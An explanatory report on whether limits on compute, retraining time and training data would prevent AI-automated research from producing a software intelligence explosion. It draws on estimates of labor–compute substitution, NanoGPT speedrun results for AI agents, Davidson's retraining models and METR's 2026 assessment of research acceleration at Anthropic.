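effort = (γ × K^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − γ) × L^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1))

The weight γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets the importance of compute relative to labor. When σ is 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1 − γ).

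If σ is below 1, labor and compute are complements, and a fixed amount of compute caps research effort no matter how much labor the laboratory adds. If σ is above 1, they are substitutes, and enough labor can make up for any shortage of compute.

Suppose a laboratory starts with one unit each of labor and compute, weighted equally, and then increases labor tenfold without adding compute. At σ = 0.5, both exponents are −1, so its effort rises to 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 10), or about 1.8 times the original level. The table shows the same calculation for other values.

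| σ | 10 times the labor | 100 times the labor | Unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.08 | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 6 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | no ceiling |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 | no ceiling |

A σ slightly below 1 still allows a large speedup. The researcher Tom Davidson calculated in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* that if σ is 0.83, an unlimited supply of superhuman AI researchers would make software progress about 30 times as fast.

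The result also depends on the weight given to compute. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated that compute accounts for about two thirds of a frontier laboratory's research spending. With that weight and a σ of 1, ten times the labor raises effort 2.2-fold, compared with 3.2-fold if labor and compute are weighted equally. Ho and Whitfill calculated that a bottleneck of this strength cuts the returns to AI research to a third, which puts all their estimates of those returns below the level that a software intelligence explosion requires.

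Such an explosion is even harder to get if σ is below 1, because research effort then has a ceiling. Progress could keep accelerating only if each discovery made the next one much easier to find. But in that case a constant number of human researchers would also have caused an explosion, which seems unlikely.

### Inferring σ from wages and chip prices

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first estimate of σ for frontier AI research. They inferred it from how laboratories responded to prices. Computation has become much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. A laboratory that can easily replace labor with compute should have responded by using far more compute per researcher, while one that needs the two in fixed proportions should have kept the ratio about the same. For a laboratory that gets its research done at the lowest possible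 cost, the formula implies

ln(compute per researcher) = constant + σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute)

If wages rise tenfold relative to the price of compute, a laboratory with a σ of 0.5 uses about 3 times as much compute per researcher as before. With a σ of 1 it uses 10 times as much, and with a σ of 2.58 about 380 times.

The data cover DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016 to 2024, Anthropic from 2022 to 2024 and DeepSeek from 2023 to 2024. Whitfill and Wu compared each laboratory with itself over time, so lasting differences between companies do not affect the result. They estimated a σ of 2.58 (standard error 0.34). By this estimate, labor and compute are strong substitutes, and AI researchers could speed up progress a lot with a fixed stock of chips.

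They then changed one assumption. In the first version, a FLOP of research compute is as useful when the largest models are huge as when they are small. But if an idea has to work in a frontier model, researchers may need to test it on something close to that size. The second version therefore replaces the amount of research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments it can pay for:

experiments = x × research compute ÷ training compute

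The factor x accounts for tests on smaller models. If researchers can learn what they need from a model trained with a thousandth of a frontier model's compute, x is 1,000.

This version gave a σ of −0.10. The formula does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At a σ of zero, extra researchers achieve nothing unless the laboratory can also run more near-frontier experiments.

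### How one assumption reverses the answer

An invented example shows how the same history can support both results. Over several years, the price of a FLOP falls by 90%, wages double and the largest training run becomes 100 times as big. A laboratory keeps the same number of researchers and uses 100 times as much compute for research.

The price of a FLOP has fallen by a factor of 20 relative to wages, and the laboratory has responded by using 100 times as many FLOP per researcher. This gives a σ of ln 100 ÷ ln 20, or about 1.5.

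The price of compute has risen when measured in frontier-size experiments. Each experiment needs 100 times as many FLOP at a tenth of the price per FLOP, so it costs 10 times as much as before, or 5 times as much relative to wages. The laboratory still runs the same number of experiments per researcher. It has not replaced any of them with labor, so σ is zero.

The real data follow this pattern. The price of compute fell sharply relative to wages, but the price of a frontier-size experiment rose faster than wages. Which of the two results to use therefore depends on whether useful experiments have to grow with the frontier.

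The data are too weak to settle this. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they used a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024 to assume it was a third of training compute at every laboratory in every year. If the true ratio was different but constant, their estimates of σ would be unaffected. But the assumption means that the number of frontier experiments never changes in the second version. They warned that the estimate from that version could be badly wrong if the ratio had changed over time.

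Many of the other figures are approximate too. The staff counts include people who do no research, and the pay data for many years come from job advertisements and salary websites. Whitfill and Wu also had to guess which chips each company was using.

They repeated the analysis with different data and methods. The first version gave a σ of 1.49 for the years since 2020 and 2.30 for DeepMind alone, but 0.89 when they calculated the price of compute differently. That last value is below 1, though within the margin of error, so even the optimistic first version does not reliably show that the inputs are substitutes. The second version always gave a value near or below zero.

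Whitfill and Wu did not choose between the versions. The first uses better data, but if it were correct, adding the size of training runs to the calculation should have made no difference. Instead, adding it changed the result completely.

### How much compute past innovations needed

Past innovations give some evidence on whether experiments have to be large. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pretraining improvements used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3. For each one, Barnett added up the compute of all the experiments reported in the paper that introduced it.

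Many of the experiments were small. The paper that introduced the Transformer used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a single machine with eight GPUs, about a millionth of the compute of Llama 3.1 405B. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no computation because they were faster ways to do the same calculation, which researchers could check without training a model. Some of these still needed many chips briefly, for example to test a new way of dividing a model among them. About half of the innovations would have been possible with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, or with only eight H100s.

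However, the experiments have been getting larger. The compute used to develop a new innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year (95 percent confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4), excluding innovations that needed almost no compute. The largest training runs have grown about 5-fold a year. Experiments therefore became about four times as large each time the largest training runs grew tenfold, which lies between the two assumptions that Whitfill and Wu tested.

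This does not prove that larger experiments were necessary. Researchers may have used more compute simply because they had more, and Barnett expects they would run smaller tests and stop unpromising ones sooner if chips were scarce.

The study also leaves out much of the compute that innovation requires. It omits failed ideas, which researchers rarely publish, and the unpublished work of closed laboratories. Most importantly, it counts the experiments in the first paper on an idea but not the later ones that showed the idea still worked in much larger models. Barnett's figures suggest that researchers can find good ideas with little compute, but they are weaker evidence that a laboratory can safely use those ideas in a frontier model without further tests.

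Josephson, a research manager at the University of Chicago's XLab, reported that the improvements that help most at large scale tend to require the most compute to find and confirm.

### Whether small gains survive in larger models

If gains on small models reliably carried over to large ones, a laboratory could do most of its research on small models and run a great many experiments on a fixed stock of chips. Studies of optimizers show how hard it is to establish that gains carry over. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) compared 11 optimizers and found that alternatives to AdamW had looked better than they were, often because researchers had tuned AdamW badly. The real advantage of the best alternatives shrank as models grew, to 1.1-fold at 1.2 billion parameters.

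*Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) reported a more hopeful result: with suitable rules for adjusting settings to model size, Muon and two similar optimizers kept their advantage from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. With less suitable rules, Muon's advantage at 1.4 billion parameters fell below 1.1-fold. A method can therefore seem to stop working in larger models when the problem is its settings.

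Sometimes a method helps less in a larger model because of another part of the model's design. *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (2026) found that starting training from smaller random parameters lowered the loss by about 0.05 in a model with 0.1 billion parameters but by only 0.003 in one with 1.5 billion. Further work traced the smaller gain to two features of the model's design, and removing their effect restored the gain.

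Both results suggest that good analysis can partly replace large experiments. A researcher who understands why a gain disappears may be able to recover it, and that understanding depends more on labor than on compute. But researchers had to train the larger models before they could notice the problem. All three studies also used models with at most 1.5 billion parameters, less than a two-hundredth of the size of Llama 3.1 405B.

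Small tests can also miss an idea's strengths. Gundlach and colleagues found that the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from 7.9-fold at a modest level of performance to 29-fold at a higher one.

They also found that combining improvements produced a smaller gain than the individual results implied. Multiplying the gains from each change alone gave a predicted total of 21.7-fold over the LSTM, but a model with all the changes gained only 7.9-fold. A laboratory with many promising ideas therefore still has to test them together, and AI researchers who produced more ideas would also create more combinations to test.

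### AI researchers on a small benchmark

AI systems already do research of this kind on small models. Much of the public evidence comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, an open contest to train a language model with 124 million parameters to a fixed loss as fast as possible. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the contest's history in *Evidence on AI R&D Progress from NanoGPT* (2026). Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to under 90 seconds.

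Four of the records were credited jointly to an AI agent and a human. METR judged the agents' ideas fairly shallow, though no more so than many recent human ones. One agent discovered that the software had been ignoring a setting for months.

Some ideas from the contest have spread to very large models. Muon, for example, began there, and developers later used it to train Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4. But one success does not show how often this happens, and METR expects that tricks specific to small models will not carry over.

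The AI company Prime Intellect ran a much larger test for *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, published in August 2026. It gave 18 models a version of the contest where the aim is to reach the target loss in as few training steps as possible. Each agent worked alone on a server with eight H200 chips, without internet access. Agents could change the optimizer and its settings, and had to confirm each record with eight training runs.

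The agents started from a method that needs 3,290 steps. The best human result was 2,600, so a model that reached 2,945 steps would close half the gap. Across 153 attempts, the best models came much closer to the human record than the rest. The table gives the best attempt by five models, using figures from Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*.

| Model | Gap closed after one day | Gap closed in total | Experiments | Days |
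|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 41% | 82% | 811 | 8.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36% | 54% | 292 | 2.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16% | 39% | 427 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19% | 36% | 963 | 6.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 8% | 8% | 185 | 1.1 |

The results after one day are the most useful for judging whether better research labor can replace compute, because every agent had used the same chips for the same time. Fable 5 had closed about five times as much of the gap as GPT-5.5. GPT-5.6 Sol eventually ran more experiments than Fable 5 but closed less than half as much of the gap. Two attempts by the same model typically differed by about 8 percentage points after a day, so the small differences in the table mean little, but the large ones are probably real.

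Nearly all the models had similar ideas, but the better ones got more out of each experiment, so skill replaced a good deal of compute on this problem. They repeated a test when the result was unclear, returned to ideas that had failed under earlier conditions and removed changes that no longer helped. Weaker models often gave up on an idea after one bad result, or mistook a bug in their own code for evidence against it.

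Skill could not replace experiments altogether. Some agents built small simulations to avoid using the chips. Kimi K3, an open Chinese model, used one to improve a calculation inside Muon. The new version was far more accurate in the simulation, but the actual training run gave a slightly worse result than before.

None of the 153 attempts produced a fundamentally new method. Prime Intellect could not tell whether this was a limit of the models or of the task. The agents also knew that a better method existed, which researchers at the frontier usually do not know.

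Agents have done even better with more chips and more information. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (May 2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 carried out about 10,000 training runs in two weeks, using about 14,000 H200-hours between them. Both beat the human record at the time of 2,990 steps, and Opus 4.7 reached 2,930.

The cost of such work shows how important experiments remain when AI provides the labor. In *Expenditure horizon*, METR (2026) gave six agents four H100 servers each and compared their progress with what people could have achieved for the same money. Human contributors need about $2,500 of labor for each 1 percent improvement. The agents matched or beat people only up to budgets of $0 to $3,000, depending on the model, although METR spent more than $10,000 on the tests.

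Experiments made up 70 to 90 percent of the cost of most of these attempts, so even free AI labor would have made them only 10 to 30 percent cheaper. METR thought its agents had wasted compute because they always had chips available, so a better setup could reduce the cost. Newer models would probably also get further on the same budget, since GPT-5.5, one of the best models METR tested, did far worse than Fable 5 in Prime Intellect's test.

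### What the benchmark leaves out

An agent in the speedrun can learn within minutes whether an idea works. METR points out that developers may have to spend millions of dollars on training to learn whether a change to pretraining helps a frontier model. They also cannot repeat such a test often, since eight training runs the size of Llama 3.1 405B's would take about a year and a half on the chips Meta used.

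The contest also has a single, exact score and leaves out much of the work on a real model, such as choosing data, post-training and keeping thousands of chips running. The bug that crashed GPT-4.5's training run, for example, would have been very hard to find on one server. Success in the speedrun is good evidence that AI can do well-defined research that needs little compute on a fixed number of chips, but weak evidence that AI can shorten the experiments before a frontier run by as much.

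Progress could therefore speed up in some areas and not in others. METR expects that checking improvements in post-training and in the efficiency of running models will take fewer resources than checking new pretraining designs. Cunningham and colleagues show why this could lead to a temporary burst of progress. Suppose half the compute needed to build a model goes to a process that AI can easily improve. Even if AI reduced the compute for that process to zero, the laboratory would still need half as much compute as before, and any further gain would have to come from the other half.

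### Better ways to measure σ

More recent forecasts have not resolved whether research labor can replace experiments. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) found a software intelligence explosion in 49 percent of simulations. But its model covers only how well AI can replace human researchers, and Tadepalli states that it does not show whether a shortage of compute for experiments could prevent an explosion. If such a shortage matters, the true probability would be lower.

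Cunningham and colleagues consider the estimates by Whitfill and Wu inconclusive and propose three better ways to measure how well labor can replace experiments. The most direct is for a laboratory to give its research teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and compute, then compare their progress. This would avoid the main weakness of the historical data, which is that wages, chip prices and the size of training runs changed together. But it would be expensive, because some teams would have to work with too few people or chips.

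A cheaper version would vary the amount of AI labor instead of the number of human researchers. A laboratory can give one team ten or a hundred times as many AI agents as another, which would be impractical with people. This experiment would also be closer to the situation forecasters want to understand.

The cheapest proposal is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice as much of both. In the standard formula, σ is below 1 if the gains from doubling each input separately multiply to less than the gain from doubling both, and above 1 if they multiply to more.

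A survey like this could probably detect a σ near zero, but little else. With equal weights, doubling the researchers raises effort by 8 percent if σ is 0.1, by 41 percent if it is 1 and by 47 percent if it is 2.58. Managers' guesses probably aren't accurate enough to distinguish 41 percent from 47. The difference becomes clear only with much larger increases in labor, which is a strong reason to do the experiment with AI agents.

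Laboratories could also publish the share of their research budgets that they spend on running AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues found no public figures for this share. OpenAI has reported that the part of its research compute used for AI coding grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026, but it has not reported how large that part has become.

Cunningham and colleagues estimated the effect of better AI on research as a whole, without first estimating σ. They calculated that progress could sustain its own acceleration if each additional point on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities raised research productivity by at least 15 percent. Their rough estimate for the period since early 2025 is 9 percent, based on a survey of Anthropic's staff that probably overstates the benefit. They think the figure has been rising, but it could fall again if AI researchers run short of compute for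 experiments.

Ho and Whitfill also want researchers to test how well methods developed in small training runs work in large ones. Outsiders can do some of this testing, but only a few companies have enough compute to test an improvement at the frontier.

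## Davidson's model: retraining when AI does the research

If AI systems could do all the work of human AI researchers and had enough compute for experiments, a laboratory would still have to train each new generation of models. Even an AI that could design a better successor in a day would have to wait months for the training run to finish. If every generation has to be trained from scratch, runaway progress seems impossible.

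Tom Davidson examined this objection in a rough research note for Forethought, *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He concluded that retraining would slow a software intelligence explosion but not prevent one. His two calculations of the delay differ widely. In one, progress takes about 20 percent longer to accelerate, and in the other the explosion takes about three times as long.

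### How research can speed itself up

Eth and Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses an invented example to show how such an explosion could work. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers contain enough ideas to halve the compute that an AI researcher needs. After two months, the same chips can run two AI researchers. The pace of progress after that depends on how many papers it takes to double efficiency again.

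| Doubling | AI researchers at work | Papers needed if ideas run out quickly | Months | Papers needed if ideas run out slowly | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

If ideas run out quickly, each doubling takes 50 percent longer than the one before, and progress slows. If they run out slowly, each doubling takes 25 percent less time. Starting with a doubling that takes 2 months, infinitely many doublings would then take a total of 2 ÷ (1 − 0.75) = 8 months. Real progress would reach some limit first.

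It is uncertain which case is closer to the truth. An explosion requires software to double more than once for each doubling of total research effort. Eth and Davidson guess that it doubles between 0.5 and 2 times, after allowing for the fixed stock of chips. In his note on retraining, Davidson assumes that an explosion would otherwise happen and asks how much the time spent on training would change it.

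### Spending efficiency on shorter runs

In his first analysis, Davidson estimates how many times software must double before the pace of progress doubles. Without retraining, his median is about five doublings, though he thinks it could be as low as two or higher than ten.

With retraining, the work has two stages, research and training, and the pace doubles only when both take half as long. Suppose that research on a new generation takes nine months and training takes three. After five doublings, research takes 4.5 months. If training still takes three, the whole cycle falls from 12 months to 7.5, which is only 1.6 times as fast. If training never became shorter, the cycle could never be more than four times as fast, even if research took no time.

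A laboratory can shorten training by giving up some capability. If it uses a doubling of training efficiency for a shorter run instead of a better model, training takes half as long. In the example, this cuts training to 1.5 months and the cycle to six months, half its starting length. The shorter run uses up one doubling of efficiency, so the pace now doubles after six doublings instead of five. In a larger example from Eth and Davidson, a 30-fold gain in efficiency cuts a run to a third of its length and still leaves a 10-fold gain for a better model. A two-month run would then take 20 days.

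The extra doubling matters more when progress would otherwise accelerate quickly. If software must double N times before the pace doubles, each doubling takes 2^(−1/N) times as long as the last, and

time until software reaches infinity = length of the first doubling ÷ (1 − 2^(−1/N))

The table applies this formula with a first doubling of one month.

| Case | Doublings needed, without and with retraining | Months without retraining | Months with retraining | Increase |
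|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's median | 5 and 6 | 7.7 | 9.2 | 19% |
| Estimate from 2026 | 2.6 and 3.6 | 4.2 | 5.7 | 34% |
| Very fast acceleration | 1 and 2 | 2.0 | 3.4 | 71% |

The middle row uses Chan and colleagues' average for the returns to research across three areas of AI research. Their calculation leaves out retraining. Starting from algorithms that double in efficiency every 4.5 months, they found that progress would become ten times as fast in about 17 months. Adding Davidson's extra doubling lengthens this to about 23 months.

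This analysis assumes that research and training alternate. In practice they overlap, so the laboratory in the example could start a new run every nine months, and training would limit how often runs start only once research took less than three months. However, the AI systems doing that research would be from an older generation, since the new one would still be in training.

### The spreadsheet model

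For the second analysis, Davidson built a simple spreadsheet model. In it, a laboratory has just finished a 100-day training run of 10²⁹ FLOP, which produced the first AI able to do all AI research. The laboratory then uses the same chips to improve that AI, spending half of the compute on research into better algorithms and half on further training. At the start, algorithms double in efficiency about every month, roughly ten times as fast as when Davidson wrote.

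The AI's productivity rises in proportion to the total effective compute of its training. This total grows slowly at first because the original run was so large. In 60 days, half of the laboratory's chips perform only 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Better algorithms make this count for about twice as much on average, so the total rises from 1.0 × 10²⁹ to 1.6 × 10²⁹ FLOP. By day 100 it is 2.5 × 10²⁹, and by day 200 it is 1.3 × 10³⁰, or 13 times the original run. (Davidson writes that the gain is 100-fold by day 200, but his table shows 13-fold.) As the AI becomes more productive, it finds better algorithms sooner, which makes further training more effective.

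In the version without retraining, all the compute goes to research and every new algorithm takes effect immediately. Davidson compared how long software takes to reach infinity in each version:

| Doublings before the pace doubles | First doubling | No retraining | After a 100-day run | After a 30-day run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 1.4 months | 8 months | 27 months | 16 months |
| 3 | 1.2 months | 5 months | 16 months | 10 months |
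| 2 | 1.1 months | 3 months | 10 months | – |
| 1.5 | 0.5 months | 1.3 months | 4.6 months | 3.2 months |

Retraining makes the explosion last about three times as long if the first run took 100 days, and about twice as long if it took 30. Davidson concluded that an explosion in less than 10 months was unlikely unless training runs had become much shorter by then, or unless laboratories made large gains without retraining. With a 100-day first run, the explosion takes less than 10 months only in the last row, an extreme case in which progress accelerates very quickly and the first doubling takes less than half as long as in the other rows.

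Only part of the threefold delay is waiting time. The version with retraining also uses half as much compute for research, so it would be slower even if training took effect at once. Retraining does cause this slowdown, but a laboratory could probably reduce it by choosing a better split of compute between training and research.

In another respect, the spreadsheet is too favourable to the explosion. It assumes that a laboratory keeps training one model and never discards the original 10²⁹ FLOP of training. The objection is about models trained from scratch, and a new design might force a laboratory to start again. Ege Erdil has built a version of the spreadsheet that assumes retraining from scratch, but the figures in the table come from Davidson's version, which assumes continual training.

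Using infinity as the finishing line makes little difference in the version without retraining, because most of the growth comes near the end. If productivity doubles three times before the pace of growth doubles, a 1,000-fold gain takes about 90 percent of the time to infinity. The finishing line does change the effect of retraining. A 13-fold gain takes about 90 days without retraining and 200 days with it, which is a little over twice as long, whereas reaching infinity takes three times as long with retraining.

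### Why the two estimates differ

The first analysis assumes that laboratories shorten their training runs as research speeds up. By the time progress is ten times as fast as in 2025, a run would have fallen from three months to about nine days. The spreadsheet starts at roughly the same speed of progress, but with a run that still took 100 days. It therefore models full automation arriving suddenly, before anyone has shortened the runs. The delay is smaller after a 30-day run for the same reason.

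So far, developers have made their training runs longer. On Epoch AI's trend, runs reach about seven and a half months by December 2026. If the first AI able to do all AI research came from a run of that length, even the 100-day figures would understate the delay.

A laboratory that expected much faster progress would have good reason to shorten its training runs. When algorithms double in efficiency every month, the formula for the longest worthwhile run gives 1 ÷ ln 2, or about 1.4 months. But a run already under way when the speedup arrived might still have months left. If an explosion starts within a year or so of such long runs, it seems more realistic to expect its duration to double or triple than to grow by 20 percent.

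### A minimum training time

Eth and Davidson argue that training runs could eventually approach zero length as long as each is somewhat shorter than the last. Ord shows that for progress to reach infinity by a fixed date, the lengths of all future training runs must also add up to a finite total. Runs of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 months and so on add up to two months, but the total for runs of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 months and so on grows without limit, even though each run is shorter than the last.

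Hardware may prevent runs from shrinking at the first of these rates. Davidson assumed that a laboratory could always parallelize training enough for half the compute to take half the time. Near the limits of parallel training, however, the shortest possible training time falls only with the square root of the compute. Halving the time then takes a 4-fold gain in efficiency, or two doublings instead of one, and Davidson's six doublings become seven. By the same rule, a run of 10²⁹ FLOP would take at least about six days on 2024 hardware, although the larger batches developers now use would lower this minimum.

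A minimum training time would still allow very fast growth. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, studied a model in which AI software helps with research only after a fixed delay. As in Ord's analysis, capability then stays finite at every date. Li and colleagues also proved how fast it grows in the long run, when its logarithm increases exponentially:

time for the logarithm to double = delay × ln 2 ÷ ln r

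Here r stands for the returns to research effort, and progress accelerates if r is above 1. With a three-month delay and an r of 1.386, the logarithm of the AI's capability doubles about every 6.4 months. Once growth has settled into this pattern, an AI that has reached 10 times its starting capability reaches 100 times that starting level after 6.4 months, 10,000 times after 13 months and 100 million times after 19. A six-month delay would double all these intervals.

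Li and colleagues present these figures as illustrations, not forecasts. The calculation assumes no limit on what software can achieve with a fixed number of chips, and such a limit would probably stop growth long before a 100-million-fold gain. The proof also requires every improvement to go through the delay, so it would not apply to a laboratory that could use some improvements immediately.

Ord thinks a less extreme path is more plausible, in which each generation improves on the last by a constant factor. Progress then accelerates while training runs get shorter, and settles into fast but steady exponential growth once they can't get any shorter. Ord suggests that governments could find out how close laboratories are to that point by requiring them to report their current generation times, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning.

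### Gains that need no new run

Both of Davidson's analyses leave out improvements to a model that already exists. A laboratory can run the model more cheaply, give it better tools and instructions, or improve it with a short period of further training. Eth and Davidson cite an analysis in which single improvements of this kind often raised performance on particular tasks as much as using more than five times the training compute would, and occasionally as much as using about 100 times.

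OpenAI's reasoning models improved a great deal during the almost 14 months in which the company reportedly released no fully retrained base model. An AI doing the research could presumably make similar gains without full retraining, in which case Davidson's estimates of the delay are too long. But the methods behind such gains also have limits. For example, reinforcement learning slows down as tasks get longer. Chan and colleagues list repeated post-training and more efficient training as possible ways around long training runs, but say it is unclear how far either can go.

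### Data as a further delay

A laboratory with short training runs still needs suitable data. Davidson returned to this problem in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026). He does not expect the amount of data to be the obstacle during a software intelligence explosion, because software progress means getting the same result from less compute and less data. Researchers can also use the same data in every experiment.

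Davidson worries more about the quality of the data. Much of the recent improvement in training data has come from human experts. OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models for its AI to learn from, and the startup Mechanize turns real software into training tasks. Once AI is better than the experts, it can't learn much by copying them. It has to create better examples itself, for instance by thinking about a problem for much longer than usual and then training on the result. He expects this to work but to take more effort and compute.

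An AI that matches human researchers on familiar methods could still fall behind them on methods it invents. AI systems know the Transformer well because people have written millions of articles and tutorials about it and programs that use it. If AI invents a replacement, no such material will exist. A few papers would not be enough, since current systems need far more examples than people do. The laboratory would have to generate a large and varied collection of examples or find a way for the AI to learn from fewer.

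Davidson argues that these problems would slow each step without stopping the acceleration. If every doubling in the example with AI researchers took 50 percent longer, the first three would take 3, 2.25 and 1.7 months instead of 2, 1.5 and 1.1. The total for all the doublings would rise from 8 months to 12, but each step would still be faster than the one before. This assumes that the slowdown stays at 50 percent. If good data became so much harder to produce that one step took a third longer than it otherwise would, the next 78 percent longer, and so on, the acceleration would disappear.

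Davidson would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the length of the explosion, but he doesn't support this judgment with a calculation comparable to the one for retraining. If the delays from retraining and data problems multiplied, the 16 months in the spreadsheet's second row could become as many as 32. Davidson takes a related problem more seriously. Some algorithms help only when developers also train with more compute, so past progress may overstate what research can achieve on a fixed stock of chips. He thinks this could plausibly prevent an explosion, but counts it as a shortage of compute.

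Others expect data to cause much longer delays. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the policy institute GovAI, told Transformer for its article *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* that AI needs real experience before it can master research, including judging which ideas are promising, coordinating many projects and running huge clusters. Much of that knowledge exists only in people's heads, and Reed expects the many small difficulties of collecting it to add several years to the process. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds training environments for frontier developers, said the work depends on scarce experts and that rushing it produces poor material.

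The disagreement is partly about timing. Davidson accepts that a lack of data could significantly delay the point at which AI can do all AI research. His claim of a modest slowdown applies after that point, when the laboratory can watch its AI researchers at work and build training tasks around their mistakes. Chan and colleagues also regard AI research as a favorable case, because AI agents can test a change and quickly see whether it helped. In biology, progress may depend on slower and more expensive real-world experiments.

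For jobs outside the laboratory, Davidson calculates that if 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their work for four months, AI would have more than 300 years of experience to learn from. Reed considered a similar plan, in which every employee of the chip manufacturer TSMC would wear a camera and explain each task. He thinks the first months of recordings would not be enough, and that developers would then need more time to learn how to use them. Davidson's figure assumes that AI will by then be able to learn from as little experience as a person does, which current systems cannot do.

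## Anthropic in 2026: faster progress without faster growth in training compute

Davidson's calculations begin once AI can do all of a laboratory's research. AI already does part of that work, so its effect on the pace of new models may be measurable. In 2026, Anthropic let METR look for this effect in the company's internal records. METR concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Training compute was still growing, but METR was confident that faster growth in it had not caused the speedup.

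### What METR saw and what it could publish

METR's assessment ran from August 12 to October 29 and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed Anthropic employees about 15 times and studied test scores for unreleased models, training compute, staff numbers and past improvements in algorithms. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) notes that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models.

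Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's report before publication. METR, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi, says that it submitted about 100 pages and that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended them in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

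Readers therefore have to trust METR on much of the evidence. METR controlled its methods and conclusions and took no payment, though it used Anthropic's models for free. It disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work. But METR depends on laboratories for this kind of access, and it acknowledged that it could lose access later if it criticized redactions. Partway through METR's work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety.

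### How the index measures progress

METR's main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index combines results from many benchmarks into one score, much like the scale on which Ho and colleagues placed 179 models. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic would make about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two.

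The interval covers only uncertainty about each model's score, not uncertainty about how to convert scores into capability. Suppose a model's result on a benchmark rises from 80 to 90 percent. How much the model has improved depends on how much harder the newly solved tasks are than the others. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on the assumptions about task difficulty. Brinsa reports that, in METR's view, most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. The problem gets worse as models approach perfect scores, because fewer unsolved tasks remain to tell them apart.

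| Estimate | Speedup |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of Anthropic's scores | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR's analysis with models from all developers | 1.4 |
| A one-time jump followed by a steeper trend | 1.6 |
| METR's overall judgment | about 2 (1.3 to 3 plausible) |

METR offered two possible explanations for why the result was lower when it included all developers' models. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do.

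dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform*, a series of comments on the forum LessWrong, and found that a one-time jump with Mythos Preview, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier pace, also fits the scores well. This matters for forecasts because a jump may happen only once, for example when a developer moves to a larger model, while a steeper trend keeps adding to capability. The newest unreleased models are evidence against a jump alone, since adding them raised the estimated speedup from about 1.7 to about 1.9, according to thezvi.

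The index also favors tasks whose answers a computer or a language model can grade. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR warned progress on "messy" tasks may not have sped up as much. Data from OpenAI give some reason to take this warning seriously. Naam found in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the length of the tasks OpenAI's models complete in real work at the company grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than forecasts based on benchmarks had implied. Naam's comparison doesn't directly test METR's estimate, because it concerns another company and compares real work with forecasts. But it shows that benchmarks can be a poor guide to the work that goes into a new model.

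### Three unreleased models

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports when Anthropic finished training three models that it had not released, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Model 2 finished training in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October, so Anthropic completed one about every six weeks.

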